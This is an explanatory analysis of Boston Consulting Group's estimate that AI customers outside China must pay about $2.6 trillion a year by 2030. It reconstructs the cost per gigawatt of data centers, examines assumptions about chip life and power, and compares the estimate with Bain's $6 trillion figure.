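# BCG's $2.6 trillion estimate of who must pay for AI infrastructure by 2030

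## What BCG estimated, and what the $2.6 trillion measures

Companies are spending very large sums on data centers, which house the specialized chips that run artificial intelligence (AI), and customers will eventually have to pay for them. In October 2026, Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm, estimated that by 2030 the AI industry outside China would need about $2.6 trillion a year from the people and organizations that use its products. That money would pay for data centers, chips and the development of new models, and would give investors a return. Companies that use AI in their work would supply $1.8 trillion of it. *Who pays for AI's $2.6 trillion build-out?* (Estrada, 2026) reported the estimate on November 3 in Fortune's newsletter for chief financial officers.

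The $2.6 trillion is a yearly amount that comes from customers, although Fortune's headline calls it a "build-out", which suggests a one-time construction bill. The $1.8 trillion is what the industry would need companies to spend on AI in 2030, "rather than a forecast of actual spending", as Estrada points out.

### How money moves through the industry

The money starts with final customers, such as a hospital that buys note-taking software or a student who subscribes to a chatbot. They pay software companies, cloud companies that rent out computing over the internet, or frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable AI models. A software company that builds on a lab's model pays the lab, often by the token, the small unit of text or other data in which sellers measure AI use.

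Labs need computing capacity to train models and to answer users' queries. They get much of it from hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data center fleets (such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet). They also rent from neoclouds, newer cloud companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips. In *Is AI Computing Power Becoming a Commodity?*, an article for BCG, Belt and Thomas (2026) describe labs signing long contracts for capacity well before they know how much they will need.

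The data center's owner then pays for chips, buildings, cooling and power. Chips and other computing equipment make up about two-thirds of the cost of a typical AI campus, and the property and its power infrastructure make up the rest, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). The owner also has to satisfy its funders. Van Nieuwerburgh lists developers, infrastructure funds and private equity investors among the shareholders, and banks and private credit funds among the lenders.

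BCG's $2.6 trillion is end-market spending, which is what final customers pay for AI products and services in a year. It excludes payments between firms in the supply chain, because those payments come out of the same money. Suppose, for example, that a law firm pays $100 a year for software that reviews contracts.

| Payment | Amount | Receiver passes on | Receiver keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm to software company | $100 | $60 | $40 |
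| Software company to frontier lab | $60 | $40 | $20 |
| Frontier lab to data center owner | $40 | $25 | $15 |
| Data center owner to suppliers of chips, buildings and power | $25 | $0 | $25 |

Only $100 entered the chain, though an analyst who added up the four payments would report a market of $225. The amounts in the last column add up to $100. Each firm pays its staff, other costs and investors out of what it keeps.

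Investors also put money into the chain, so for a while a lab can pay its data center more than its customers pay the lab. Belt and Thomas note that many labs are not yet highly profitable but can still raise money by selling shares. Those investors expect their money back with a profit, so BCG includes their returns in the total that customers must eventually cover.

Double counting matters here because other published totals add the layers together and come close to $2.6 trillion. Belt and Thomas project that the "AI compute" market will grow from $360 billion in 2025 to roughly $2.3 trillion in 2030. They count sales of AI chips, rental of computing time on those chips, and tokens that end users consume, so the same dollar can appear in all three.

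The article also gives enough figures to estimate the size of each layer. Belt and Thomas assume that better trading could capture 3% to 4% of the market's value, a gain of $12–17 billion for chips, $22–34 billion for rentals and $32–46 billion for tokens. Dividing the gains by those percentages puts the chip layer at a little over $400 billion, rentals at $730 billion to $850 billion, and tokens at about $1.1 trillion. Only the token layer resembles end-market spending, and it is less than half of $2.6 trillion. The two BCG figures may still be compatible, since customers also pay for software and services built on tokens, but then a large part of the $2.6 trillion has to come from something other than metered use of models. Alternatively, BCG's assumptions may have changed between July and October.

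A forecast from Gartner, a technology research firm, is easier to confuse with BCG's estimate because the number is the same. tcworld's *Worldwide AI spending could double in 2026* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Gartner put worldwide AI spending for the year at $2.6 trillion. *AI spend soars to unprecedented levels* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Gartner had raised the figure to $2.7 trillion by September. About $1.4 trillion of the May total is infrastructure, such as servers and chips, and Gartner's analyst John-David Lovelock said that technology companies and hyperscalers had so far driven most AI spending. Much of Gartner's total is therefore money that the industry itself spends and that customers in BCG's sense have yet to pay back, so the matching figures don't mean that the world already spends what the industry will need in 2030.

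### Requirement, forecast and construction cost

BCG's figure is the spending needed to cover the industry's costs and its investors' returns. BCG worked it out from those costs, much as a landlord works out the rent needed to cover a mortgage, upkeep and a reasonable profit. Neither calculation depends on whether anyone will pay that amount. Data center size is usually measured in gigawatts, the electrical power a site can draw, and BCG estimates that each gigawatt opening in 2026 must bring in about $15 billion in revenue.

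A forecast would instead start with customers' budgets, the prices they face and the uses they find for AI, and estimate how much they will probably spend. That amount can differ from the requirement by any amount. If customers spend less than the requirement, the data centers still exist and their owners still owe money on them. Estrada warns that weak demand could then set off price wars and cause losses for model providers and data center operators.

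BCG partly addresses how customers could pay. In what Estrada calls an illustrative scenario, companies reach $1.8 trillion by moving $857 billion out of existing technology budgets and adding $937 billion of new money. In Estrada's account, BCG does not say how likely this scenario is.

BCG's figure is for a full year of spending, but AI companies often publish run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue, often a single month's, scaled up to a year. When a company is growing fast, its run rate is higher than what customers paid over the past twelve months, so using it can overstate the industry's progress toward the requirement.

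Construction cost is a different quantity again. Accountants class it as capital expenditure, or capex: money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Estimates of it vary a good deal, partly because they cover different years and places:

- Belt and Thomas assume $3.6 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure from 2026 through 2030, and give $6 trillion as the high end of analysts' projections for the same years.
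- Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* (2026) has a baseline of about $7.6 trillion from 2026 through 2031. Spending in 2030 alone is $1.58 trillion, of which $1.07 trillion goes on computing equipment, $433 billion on data centers and $72 billion on power.
- Van Nieuwerburgh arrives at about $10.3 trillion for the United States alone from 2025 through 2032, including early spending on sites that open after 2032.

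All of these totals are larger than $2.6 trillion, but each works out at less than $2.6 trillion a year. Reading $2.6 trillion as the cost of the build-out therefore makes construction look cheaper than any of these estimates do. It also obscures that customers would have to pay $2.6 trillion again the following year.

Customers can owe more in a year than builders spend that year because the two amounts cover different things. An owner spreads the cost of an asset over its useful life, the number of years the owner expects it to earn money. BCG assumes an average of five years for AI chips, so $50 billion of chips adds $10 billion a year to the amount customers must cover. In 2030, customers would be paying a share of the cost of equipment from several earlier years. They would also be paying for electricity, the training of new models, the costs of the software companies and labs between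 them and the builders, and the investors' returns.

Because companies pay for a data center before they earn from it, discussions of who finances AI infrastructure often refer to operating cash flow and free cash flow. Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in before capital expenditure (capex), and free cash flow is what remains afterward. Van Nieuwerburgh cites projections that the combined capex of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will exceed $800 billion in 2026, more than their combined operating cash flow. Together, the five would then have negative free cash flow and would need savings or outside money to cover the difference.

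### Who would pay

BCG divides the $2.6 trillion among four groups. The shares in the last column follow from the amounts that Estrada reports.

| Source of spending | Amount a year by 2030 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprises | $1.8 trillion | 70% |
| Consumers | $366 billion | 14% |
| Hyperscalers' internal use | $204 billion | 8% |
| Emerging technologies, such as physical AI | $200 billion | 8% |

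The amounts add up to $2.57 trillion, which rounds to BCG's $2.6 trillion. The enterprise figure is rounded, since the two parts of the budget scenario come to $1.794 trillion.

BCG's estimate depends mainly on enterprise spending, meaning AI spending by companies and other organizations that use AI in their work. The estimate already includes about $1 billion a day from consumers. If consumers paid twice that, the extra money would replace only a fifth of the required enterprise spending.

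The two smaller groups are harder to interpret. When hyperscalers use their own data centers to improve their own products, such as by choosing which advertisements to show, no outside customer pays. BCG in effect treats them as their own customers, and the $204 billion must come from their other earnings. Without it, the industry must collect about $2.37 trillion from outside buyers. "Physical AI" usually means AI that controls robots, vehicles and other machines. It is a kind of product, while the other three groups are kinds of buyer. The buyer of a warehouse robot, for example, is presumably a company, so the true share of enterprises may be somewhat above 70%.

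The estimate covers spending worldwide except in China, but the infrastructure costs behind it fall mainly in the United States, where companies are building most of the new capacity. A German manufacturer's AI subscription therefore counts toward the $2.6 trillion and may well help pay for a data center in Virginia.

Outsiders can check this addition more easily than the total. Estrada reports two of BCG's inputs, the five-year chip life and the $15 billion per gigawatt. Her article does not give the number of gigawatts BCG expects to be running in 2030, the rate of return it allows investors, the sum it sets aside for developing models, or how it divided the total among the four groups. A modest change in any of the first three could move the total by hundreds of billions of dollars. The $2.6 trillion is best read as a round number that depends on a particular pace of construction.

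### BCG's stake in the answer

BCG sells advice to companies, and a growing share of that advice is about AI. BCG (2026) reported revenue of $14.4 billion for 2025, with over 40% from AI- and technology-focused services. AI services alone brought in a quarter of the total, according to Bloomberg's *Boston Consulting Group Says AI Work Brought 25% of 2025 Revenue* (2026). In an interview that BCG republished, its chief executive, Christoph Schweizer, describes a near "infinite need" among companies for help in rolling out AI. The industry would need $1.8 trillion a year from these same kinds of companies.

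BCG also has ties to the sellers. In February 2026 it announced a multiyear expansion of its partnership with OpenAI. On November 18, three weeks after the estimate came out, it announced a collaboration with Microsoft in which both are investing.

These interests would not obviously inflate the $2.6 trillion, since a large requirement is unwelcome news for the AI companies that have to meet it. The interests matter more for BCG's opinion on whether customers can and should pay. In its two-sentence summary of the analysis, dated October 29, BCG calls the $2.6 trillion "annual revenue" and promises to show "why that is feasible". Clark O'Niell, BCG's global lead for AI, infrastructure and cyber, was more careful when speaking to Estrada, calling the total achievable, "but it's not guaranteed".

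O'Niell also argued that companies should weigh the cost of falling behind their competitors as well as the immediate financial return. BCG sells AI projects, so it has an evident reason to say this, and Estrada answers that fear of falling behind is no substitute for a business case. Some of BCG's other conduct suggests that it isn't just promoting AI spending. On its biggest AI projects, more of its pay now depends on whether the client reaches goals such as lower costs, so BCG loses money if the projects fail. O'Niell also advises most corporate buyers to avoid long-term commitments to a fixed price per token, because AI prices keep falling. That is sensible advice for a customer, but it makes the $1.8 trillion harder to reach, because the less companies pay for each token, the more tokens they have to buy before the industry covers its costs.

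## How the cost of a data center becomes a revenue target

Two of BCG's inputs are public, both reported by Estrada. Chips last five years on average, and each gigawatt opening in 2026 must bring in about $15 billion. Estrada doesn't give the period for the $15 billion, but it must be a year, because a gigawatt costs about $41 billion to build and $15 billion over its whole life would leave the owner with a huge loss. Her article also leaves out the steps that lead to the $15 billion, but the method is standard, and public cost data are good enough to reconstruct most of the calculation.

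### The four parts of the calculation

A cost-recovery model adds up what a data center costs its owner and its users in a year, and treats the sum as the revenue that customers must supply:

**Revenue needed per year = capital cost ÷ useful life + return on capital + power and operations + model development**

Accountants call the first term straight-line depreciation. Owners calculate it separately for each kind of asset because a building outlasts several sets of chips.

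The return on capital is what investors expect for tying up their money. If they invest $41 billion in a site and want 10% a year, they expect $4.1 billion in the first year, in addition to eventually getting the $41 billion back.

Power and operations covers the running costs of electricity, staff, repairs and insurance. Unlike the other costs, model development is an expense of the lab that rents the data center rather than of the data center itself. It includes researchers' pay, data and the computing used for training, which occupies chips that could otherwise serve paying customers. If labs use a quarter of their capacity for training, the other three-quarters must earn enough to pay for all the capacity.

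### One gigawatt, worked through

The cost figures come from Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, who prices a campus that draws 200 megawatts. Cooling and other overheads take about a sixth of that power, leaving 167 megawatts for computing. A rack of 72 current Nvidia chips draws about 142 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 10 kilowatts for a rack of ordinary servers. The site can therefore power roughly 1,170 of the Nvidia racks. They cost about $4 million each, and the rest of the computing system brings the equipment total to $5.6 billion. The building and its cooling cost $2.2 billion, and new power infrastructure costs $0.4 billion.

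Five such campuses add up to one gigawatt. Together they hold about 420,000 chips and cost $41 billion, with $28 billion going to computing equipment, $11 billion to facilities and $2 billion to power infrastructure. In a March draft of the same paper, Van Nieuwerburgh reached the same equipment cost with a rougher method, allocating 70% of the site's power to AI chips at $40 million per megawatt. The agreement gives the figure some support, but both estimates come from the same author.

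Converting the $41 billion into a yearly figure requires assumptions, and the ones here are illustrative. Equipment lasts five years, as in BCG's estimate, while buildings and power infrastructure last 20. Investors want a 10% annual return on all the money they put in. The site runs at full power all year, and electricity costs $70 per megawatt-hour.

| Item | Capital cost | Useful life | Yearly share of cost | 10% return | Yearly total |
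|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $28 billion | 5 years | $5.6 billion | $2.8 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Facilities | $11 billion | 20 years | $0.55 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.65 billion |
| Power infrastructure | $2 billion | 20 years | $0.1 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Electricity | | | | | $0.6 billion |
| Total | $41 billion | | $6.25 billion | $4.1 billion | about $11 billion |

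Computing equipment accounts for two-thirds of the capital cost but more than three-quarters of the yearly bill, because the owner has little time to earn it back. Electricity, which gets much of the public attention, is about 6% of the yearly bill. Doubling its price would raise the bill about as much as the chips wearing out six months early. The return matters far more, with each extra percentage point adding $410 million to the bill.

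The $11 billion is high in one respect, because it includes a 10% return on the full $41 billion, which is right only in the first year. By the start of the fifth year, the owner has recovered most of the equipment's cost, and the same method gives about $8.5 billion. A level yearly payment, like that on a fixed-rate mortgage, would be about $9.5 billion. It would give investors 10% on whatever they were still owed and repay them in full over each asset's life.

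However, data center owners can't count on level revenue, because an hour on an older chip tends to sell for less as newer chips arrive. Suppose chip revenue falls by 20% a year. To give investors the same 10% return, the equipment would have to earn $10.5 billion in its first year, compared with $7.4 billion under level payments, falling to $4.3 billion by its fifth. The whole site's first-year target would then be about $12.7 billion. A single revenue figure per gigawatt doesn't show this decline, and Estrada doesn't say in the article whether BCG's $15 billion is a first-year amount or an average.

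Other estimates of the capital cost lead to a somewhat lower yearly bill. Goldman Sachs's inputs imply about $40 billion per gigawatt, nearly the same total as Van Nieuwerburgh's, but with only $22 billion in computing equipment and $15 billion in the data center. Because more of the money goes into longer-lasting assets, the yearly bill drops to about $10 billion. S&P Global (2026), a credit-rating and data company, puts the capital cost at $25 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt for a data center that serves users, at September 2025 prices. With the same split and assumptions, the yearly bill would be only $7 billion to $8 billion.

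Higher building costs could also raise the yearly bill. Van Nieuwerburgh's facilities cost $11 million per megawatt, while Goldman Sachs reports that market commentary puts the next generation of AI data centers at $15 million to $20 million. At $20 million, the yearly bill would rise by about $1.4 billion. Goldman Sachs also questions whether such buildings will last, because some developers are finding that data centers designed less than two years ago may lack the power and cooling that the newest chips need. Halving the life of the facilities and power infrastructure to ten years would add $650 million a year, much less than the effect of changes in chip life.

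All of these figures leave out model development and every running cost except electricity. Those missing costs are the most natural explanation for why BCG's $15 billion is about $4 billion above the main example. Training alone could account for nearly all of the gap. If it took up a quarter of capacity, each gigawatt serving customers would have to bring in about $14.6 billion. But a higher return for investors could explain the gap equally well. If they wanted 20% a year, the required revenue would be $15.1 billion even without model development. BCG's figure is therefore plausible given what data centers cost, but outsiders can't tell how much of it pays for research and how much is profit.

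### How long AI chips last

Chip life is the most contested of these inputs. The table recalculates the example for equipment lives of three and eight years, with the other inputs unchanged.

| Life of computing equipment | Revenue needed in first year | Level yearly payment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $14.7 billion | $13.4 billion |
| 5 years | $11.0 billion | $9.5 billion |
| 8 years | $8.9 billion | $7.4 billion |

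Shortening the life from five years to three adds $3.7 billion to the first-year target, while extending it to eight removes only $2.1 billion. Across 100 gigawatts, the shorter life would cost customers about $370 billion more a year, slightly above the $366 billion that BCG estimates the industry would need from consumers.

Published models differ within this range. McKinsey, another consulting firm, assumed in a 2025 estimate that AI chips would be replaced every four years, according to MUFG's *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025), a note from the Japanese bank's American arm. A four-year life would put the first-year target at about $12.4 billion. Goldman Sachs tests chip lives from three to seven years and calls chip life the most influential variable in the total cost of the build-out.

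Companies' accounts cannot be used to settle how long AI chips will be worth running, because the schedule for writing them off is management's own estimate. Goldman Sachs says companies typically write off the chips over four to six years. The choice has a large effect on reported profit. An owner with $28 billion of equipment records a yearly expense of $7 billion on a four-year schedule and $4.7 billion on a six-year one, with the same machines and the same revenue. Managers therefore have a reason to prefer a long schedule.

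Many analysts think the schedules are too long, according to Goldman Sachs. Nvidia now releases a new chip design every year, and each generation does much more work per dollar than the one before, so a chip that still functions can stop being worth the electricity and space it uses. If that happened after three years to equipment on a five-year schedule, the owner of a one-gigawatt site would still have $11.2 billion of cost on its books for equipment that no longer earned anything. Van Nieuwerburgh makes a related point about lenders who treat AI chips like aircraft, which leasing companies have financed for decades. He argues that a chip's value, unlike an aircraft's, depends on what kind of AI model becomes popular.

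However, Goldman Sachs found in May 2026 that Nvidia's A100 chip, which dates from 2020, and its H100, from 2022, still rented for enough to suggest useful lives of five to six years or more. Old chips probably hold their value because AI work varies so much in difficulty. A lab trains its largest model on the newest chips, then moves older ones to easier jobs, such as answering simple queries or generating training data for other models. Chips that are already paid off can do this work cheaply.

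Goldman Sachs cautions that labs have been desperately short of computing capacity, and that in a shortage even poor equipment can be rented out. This weakens the evidence considerably, because the high rents may reflect conditions in 2026 more than the quality of the chips. If demand fell short of what builders expected, old chips would presumably lose their renters first, and the five-year assumption would fail when the industry was already missing its revenue target.

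A shortage of electricity can shorten the time a chip stays in use, while a shortage of chips can lengthen it. A site that can't get more power can only increase its computing by replacing old chips with ones that do more per watt, so its owner may scrap equipment that still makes money. A long chip life therefore depends partly on power being easier to get than it is now.

BCG's five-year assumption falls in the middle of the accounting range, and nothing published so far makes it unreasonable, but it is less certain than a single number makes it look. Belt and Thomas wrote for BCG in July that chips "depreciate rapidly", that their resale value is uncertain and that lenders have to guess at it. If an owner could sell its equipment after five years for a fifth of what it paid, the yearly bill would fall by about $1.1 billion. Goldman Sachs assumes a resale value of zero.

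### How many gigawatts the total implies

BCG's calculation also depends on how much capacity is running in 2030. At $15 billion per gigawatt, the $2.6 trillion that customers must pay corresponds to about 173 gigawatts.

This division is only a rough check, because the $15 billion applies to capacity that opens in 2026. By 2030, the chips in those sites will be near the end of their assumed lives, and newer chips with different prices will be running alongside them. The result also depends on the $15 billion and the $2.6 trillion covering the same costs. If the $2.6 trillion also includes the staff costs and profits of software companies that build on AI models, it corresponds to fewer gigawatts, possibly far fewer.

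Electricity forecasts suggest that 173 gigawatts is too high. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA), in its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook*, expects the world's data centers to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030. Running 173 gigawatts at full power all year would take about 1,500 terawatt-hours. Real sites draw less than their maximum, but even at two-thirds of it, AI data centers outside China would use up the IEA's entire figure, leaving nothing for China or for the ordinary data centers that run websites, email and company databases.

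*Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the IEA expects 120 gigawatts of new data center capacity by the end of the decade, again with China included. More than three-quarters of it, or over 90 gigawatts, would be for AI servers. At BCG's rate, 90 gigawatts would need $1.35 trillion a year, about half of the $2.6 trillion. AI capacity that was already running would add to this, but probably not enough to double it. *The AI Infrastructure Buildout*, by the technology research firm Creative Strategies, cites industry estimates that new AI chips needed only about 6 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and will need 12 in 2026 and nearly 20 in 2027. Reaching 173 gigawatts by 2030 would then take about 45 gigawatts of new capacity a year for three years.

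Van Nieuwerburgh counts 183 gigawatts of announced data center projects that would open in the United States alone by 2032, with another 118 to follow. The IEA doubts that power grids can support projects on this scale. O'Sullivan reports that in several major markets, the data centers already announced would draw more power than the local electricity system now supplies at its peak. A data center takes two or three years to build, and a high-voltage line or substation takes roughly twice as long. The IEA also used satellite measurements to identify 93 large AI sites under construction, with a combined capacity of about 50 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of Great Britain. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) makes the same comparison. At $15 billion a year per gigawatt, those sites would need $750 billion a year from customers.

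Grid limits would lower BCG's total by slowing the build-out, because customers don't have to pay in 2030 for capacity that hasn't opened. But delays also make the capacity that does open more expensive. When a finished building without chips waits a year for its power connection, investors lose about $1.3 billion in returns per gigawatt. If the chips are already installed, the loss is $4.1 billion per gigawatt, and the equipment is a year closer to being out of date before it has produced any revenue. Some developers avoid the wait by building power plants on site, which Goldman Sachs counts as one way bottlenecks lead companies to spend capital twice.

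Goldman Sachs mainly expects such bottlenecks to spread the build-out over more years without making it much smaller. If so, some of the revenue BCG assigns to 2030 belongs a few years later. Goldman Sachs also describes a worse case, in which enough projects stall at once that investors cut their plans because they start to doubt whether the customers will ever appear.

### What matches BCG's July figures

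Two of the numbers that Belt and Thomas published in July allow a further check. The $2.3 trillion compute market is a yearly amount for 2030, while the $3.6 trillion of investment covers five years.

The investment figure is easier to compare because it can be converted into capacity. At Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion per gigawatt, $3.6 trillion pays for about 88 gigawatts, close to the IEA's 90. The true number would be a little lower, since some of the money would go toward replacing worn-out chips. The table compares the different bases.

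| Basis | Gigawatts | Yearly revenue at $15 billion each |
|---|---|---|
| BCG's November total, divided by $15 billion | 173 | $2.6 trillion |
| $6 trillion of investment, the high end of projections that Belt and Thomas cite | 146 | $2.2 trillion |
| New AI capacity by 2030 in the IEA's outlook | 90 | $1.35 trillion |
| $3.6 trillion of investment, BCG's July assumption | 88 | $1.3 trillion |
| The 93 large AI sites under construction | 50 | $0.75 trillion |

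Building 173 gigawatts at today's prices would cost about $7.1 trillion, nearly twice what BCG assumed in July. That is also more than Belt and Thomas's high case of $6 trillion and the $6 trillion figure in *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI's $6 Trillion Buildout* (Quinn, 2026), from the rival consulting firm Bain.

BCG may have raised its expectations between July and November. The July assumption was also modest, and Belt and Thomas used it to estimate how much data center owners could save on interest, not to forecast what the industry would build. Or BCG may have roughly 90 to 110 gigawatts in mind, with about $1 trillion of the $2.6 trillion paying for things other than data centers and models, such as the software and services that companies build on top. This second reading fits better with the IEA's outlook, and it also fits the July market projection, in which the tokens that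 users buy make up only about $1.1 trillion.

The rest of the July projection is much harder to reconcile with other figures. In it, the compute market grows by about 45% a year from $360 billion in 2025. But the research firm IDC counted $318 billion of spending on AI infrastructure in 2025 (*AI Infrastructure Spending Caps Historic Year at ~$90 Billion in Q4 2025*, 2026). If BCG's chip layer covered the same purchases, the remaining $42 billion would be too little to cover all the computing time that AI companies rented and all the tokens that users bought that year.

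BCG's July figures imply chip sales of a little over $400 billion in 2030, while IDC expects AI infrastructure spending to pass $1 trillion in 2029. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, $400 billion would equip about 14 gigawatts of data center capacity, which is less than new chips will need in 2027 according to industry estimates. Either BCG defines chip sales very narrowly or its July market model assumed a much slower build-out than the one now under way.

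The July market figure of $2.3 trillion therefore can't confirm the November figure of $2.6 trillion, even though the two are close. The investment figure is more useful because it raises doubt about how much capacity BCG's November estimate assumes. If the estimate assumes about 100 gigawatts, its construction assumptions are in line with what the IEA expects grids to deliver, but if it assumes 173 gigawatts, a good part of the $2.6 trillion is for data centers that may not have power by 2030.

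## Other estimates of the revenue AI must earn

A month before BCG published its estimate, Bain estimated that AI must earn about $6 trillion a year in revenue by 2031, more than twice BCG's figure. Quinn's title for Bain's chapter calls this a "$6 Trillion Buildout", but the figure is yearly revenue, like BCG's. Bain estimates that construction will cost $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion by 2030, which is the range to compare with the $7.1 trillion that 173 gigawatts would cost.

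Estimates of this kind go back to David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, who posed "AI's $600 billion question" in 2024. Cahn doubled Nvidia's yearly chip sales to estimate the full cost of the data centers, then doubled the result to leave a profit for the companies using the computing. Later estimates use more inputs but still start with the industry's spending and work backward to what customers must pay.

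### Bain's calculation

Bain expects yearly spending on AI infrastructure to reach $1.5 trillion by 2031. Dina (2026), in *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*, reports that this covers new data centers and computing equipment, plus upgrades to the chips, memory and networking already installed. Bain assumes capital spending is about 25% of the industry's revenue, in line with trends among cloud providers, so spending $1.5 trillion a year would require $6 trillion in yearly revenue.

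Bain also estimates where the money could come from. The last amount in the table is $6 trillion minus Bain's other figures.

| Source of revenue | Amount a year by 2031 |
|---|---|
| Existing enterprise uses | $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion |
| Consumer subscriptions and advertising | $200 billion to $400 billion |
| Chatbots that carry ads and replace much of web search | $100 billion to $200 billion or more |
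| Self-driving vehicles, drones and industrial automation | $400 billion |
| Physical AI, such as robots and factory simulations | $900 billion |
| Products that do not yet exist | $2.7 trillion to $3.4 trillion |

Existing uses supply $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion of the $6 trillion, which leaves a gap of $4.2 trillion to $4.8 trillion. Kobie (2026), in *Here's how AI could pay for itself*, writes that about $4 trillion must come from applications nobody knows of yet. This is somewhat overstated, since Bain estimates amounts for three new markets, but about half of the $6 trillion still has no product to generate it. Bain's examples of possible sources are drug discovery, mental health support and new materials for batteries and chips.

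Some of BCG's amounts for new markets are also generous. If people ask a chatbot instead of using a search engine, much of the advertising money will move from search to chatbots, and Google will partly be replacing its own sales. For the $900 billion from physical AI, BCG assumes that the technology cuts research and manufacturing costs by 10%. If the $900 billion is the whole saving, manufacturers would have to pay all of it to their AI suppliers and would have little reason to buy.

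Bain's analysts, quoted by Kobie, also say that paying for the infrastructure sustainably will require adding "approximately 1% to the annual global GDP growth rate". World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so an extra percentage point of growth for five years would add about $6 trillion to annual output. AI companies would have to collect nearly all of that extra output or take revenue from other industries.

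### Why Bain's total is more than twice BCG's

Bain and BCG may not differ much on how many data centers the industry will build. Bain expects nearly 150 gigawatts of new capacity by 2030, which would almost triple the world's total in five years. The IEA expects 120 gigawatts. At BCG's $15 billion per gigawatt, Bain's figure would require about $2.25 trillion a year in revenue, less than BCG's $2.6 trillion.

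Bain and Van Nieuwerburgh don't seem to differ much on construction costs either. Kobie reports that Bain puts the cost of Meta's 600-megawatt Prometheus data center at about $24 billion, or $40 billion per gigawatt, which is almost the same as Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion.

Bain's $6 trillion divided among 150 gigawatts comes to $40 billion per gigawatt a year. Customers would in effect pay the full construction cost of every new site each year. This somewhat overstates the requirement per gigawatt, because the $6 trillion is for 2031 and the industry will have built more by then. If all $1.5 trillion of that year's spending went into new sites, it would add about 37 gigawatts, and customers would still have to pay $32 billion per gigawatt.

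The later year explains only a small part of the difference. Bain estimates that Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle could spend $780 billion on capital expenditure in 2026. Reaching $1.5 trillion in 2031 would require growth of about 14% a year. One more year of growth at that rate would raise BCG's total to about $3 trillion.

Some of the remaining difference may be due to scope, since Bain's estimate appears to cover the whole world while BCG's leaves out China. But China would have to account for about half of Bain's total to close the gap, which is hard to believe when companies are building most of the new capacity in the United States.

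That leaves the 25% ratio as the main cause of the difference between the two estimates. BCG adds up costs, while Bain uses a ratio from cloud companies, whose revenue also has to pay for programmers, salespeople, taxes and a healthy profit.

The effect is easier to see in a data center fleet that has stopped growing, because its owner spends only enough to replace what wears out. In the one-gigawatt example, replacement costs $6.25 billion a year. If that were 25% of revenue, the gigawatt would need $25 billion of revenue a year. Its capital cost, return and electricity come to only about $11 billion, so the other $14 billion would have to cover developing models, writing and selling software, and extra profit. Replacement spending would be 42% of revenue at BCG's $15 billion, and 57% at $11 billion.

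The ratio can be higher still while companies are expanding, because they pay now for sites that will earn money later. If chips last five years, those bought in 2026 will need replacing in 2031. Computing equipment is about two-thirds of the cost of a site, so replacing what companies buy in 2026 would cost roughly $530 billion, or about a third of Bain's $1.5 trillion. Most of the remainder would pay for growth. Dividing the whole $1.5 trillion by a ratio that suits a mature business therefore assumes that customers in 2031 must pay for capacity that will mainly serve later customers.

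The ratio of spending to revenue at the five largest builders is now above 25%. At 25%, spending of $780 billion would require combined revenue of $3.1 trillion in 2026, well above what the five companies take in. Bain said in 2025 that it had studied "sustainable" ratios, so 25% is presumably the ratio it thinks the industry must eventually reach.

The result is very sensitive to that judgment. In the table, yearly spending stays at $1.5 trillion and only the ratio changes.

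| Capital spending as a share of revenue | Revenue needed in 2031 | Left after existing uses | Left after all the sources Bain puts an amount on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $6 trillion | $4.2 trillion to $4.8 trillion | $2.7 trillion to $3.4 trillion |
| 40% | $3.75 trillion | $1.95 trillion to $2.55 trillion | $0.45 trillion to $1.15 trillion |
| 60% | $2.5 trillion | $0.7 trillion to $1.3 trillion | nothing |

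At 60%, Bain's method gives nearly the same answer as BCG's. The industry would no longer need unknown products, but it would still need at least $700 billion a year from new markets such as robots and self-driving vehicles.

A ratio between 40% and 60% probably suits AI better than 25%. Chips make up much of the cost of an AI service, and they need replacing often. But 60% would leave little to spare in an industry that had stopped growing. In the one-gigawatt example, revenue at that ratio would cover electricity and a return of about 9%, but not the development of new models. BCG's total is therefore toward the low end of what the ratio method supports, and Bain's $6 trillion looks too high as a minimum.

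### How much companies can supply

The two firms' estimates conflict more directly on enterprise revenue, whichever ratio is used. BCG's calculation requires $1.8 trillion from enterprises in 2030. Bain expects existing enterprise uses to bring in between $1 trillion and $1.4 trillion in 2031, which is $400 billion to $800 billion less than BCG requires and a year later.

The firms' estimates are much closer for consumers. BCG estimates that consumers must pay $366 billion, which is near the top of Bain's range of $200 billion to $400 billion.

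Both enterprise figures could be right, since BCG's is what the industry needs and Bain's is what it might earn, in which case AI companies would miss BCG's target. The two figures could also measure different things. Dina reports that Bain's figure is revenue for AI providers from five kinds of work: software development, sales, marketing, customer service and IT. It may therefore leave out what a hospital spends on AI to read scans, or what a bank spends on AI to check loan applications. BCG's figure may also include money that companies spend on AI projects but don't pay to AI providers.

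Companies would presumably buy most robots and industrial systems too. Adding Bain's $900 billion for physical AI and $400 billion for self-driving vehicles and automation brings its enterprise total to between $2.3 trillion and $2.7 trillion. BCG's comparable total for enterprises and emerging technologies is $2 trillion. Bain is more optimistic on this count, but only because it expects a lot of revenue from machines few companies have bought yet, while BCG's estimate requires just $200 billion from all emerging technologies.

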